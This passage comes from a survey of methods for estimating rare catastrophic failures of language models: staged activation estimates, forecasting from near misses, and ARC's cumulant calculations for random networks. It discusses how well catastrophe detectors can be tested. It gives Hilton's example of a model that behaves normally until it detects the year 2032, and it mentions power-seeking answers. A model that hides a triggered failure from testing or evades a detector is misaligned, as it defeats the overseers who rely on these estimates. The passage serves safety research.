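Parulekar and Liu introduced a method that moves a set of activations towards the failure in stages. If 10% of the activations get through each of nine stages, the estimated probability of failure is one in a billion. This method was often the most accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. The recombination method, which tends to overestimate, did better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily. The heavier penalty is more relevant to catastrophes, because an underestimate could lead an operator to rely on a detector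 that isn't good enough.

All of these experiments used small models and a single output token. A catastrophe would probably involve a long series of actions, and ordinary inputs are much more complicated than random text.

### Forecasting from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used larger models and more realistic failures, such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. Because a prompt that looks safe may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer, they measured this chance for each prompt in a small test, then used the ten highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set of prompts.

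Suppose the worst prompt among 100 has a one in 10⁸ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst among 1,000 has a one in 10⁴ chance. Multiplying the number of prompts by ten has halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, the worst among 10,000 will have a 1% chance, and the worst among 100,000 will have a 10% chance. A developer could therefore anticipate harmful answers from a larger set of prompts even if the small test had produced none.

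When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of settings, the figure was 72%, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. The method also forecast fairly well whether a system prompt would make a model choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

Developers could probably apply the same idea to a detector. They would run each of 1,000 staged failures many times, measure how often each one gets past the detector, and forecast the highest rate among 100,000 failures. This would get more information out of a limited set of failures than just counting misses.

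But the forecasts depend on future cases coming from the same source as the tested ones. If a model fails only when it receives a signal that never appears in the test, none of the tested prompts will show a rising trend. Jones and colleagues also extended the forecasts by at most a factor of 1,000.

### Calculating instead of sampling

ARC has since made progress on a more accurate version of layer-by-layer modelling. Its guiding conjecture is that every network has a short explanation of its structure that would make calculation at least as accurate as random testing for the same compute. ARC expects calculation to do much better when the network has a lot of structure, as trained networks do.

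*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a calculation that tracks cumulants. The simplest cumulants are the mean and covariance, and higher ones measure how the activations depart from a Gaussian. Tracking them reduces the kind of error in the example of a neuron that removes negative values.

The networks had random weights and were multilayer perceptrons, simple networks without the attention layers of a language model. For a network of fixed depth with n neurons per layer, Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs about n times less compute than sampling to reach the same accuracy, if n is large and the required accuracy is high enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the algorithm was about 1,000 times better than sampling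 with two hidden layers and 10–100 times better with four. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. In one test, it used about as much compute as drawing 5,695 random samples. For probabilities below 1 in 5,695, an estimate from that many samples is worse than guessing zero, but the method had a typical error of less than 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that.

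This is the first of ARC's results to show clearly that calculation can beat sampling at estimating rare events in a neural network. But it doesn't yet help anyone test a catastrophe detector, because a network with random weights hasn't learned anything. Wu and colleagues think extending the method to trained networks will probably require watching the training process to identify the structure it creates. In a personal account of the work, an ARC researcher writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that it has spent very little time on real-world inputs.

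The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimation algorithms, but the contest still covers only random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

Even a perfectly calculated probability applies only to a particular distribution of inputs. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If the distribution contains no inputs that look like 2032, the calculated probability of a catastrophe could be zero. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough that every input the model might receive has at least a tiny probability. Such a distribution could include inputs nobody knows how to construct, but those inputs might be so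 improbable that the estimate stays close to zero even if the model is certain to encounter one.
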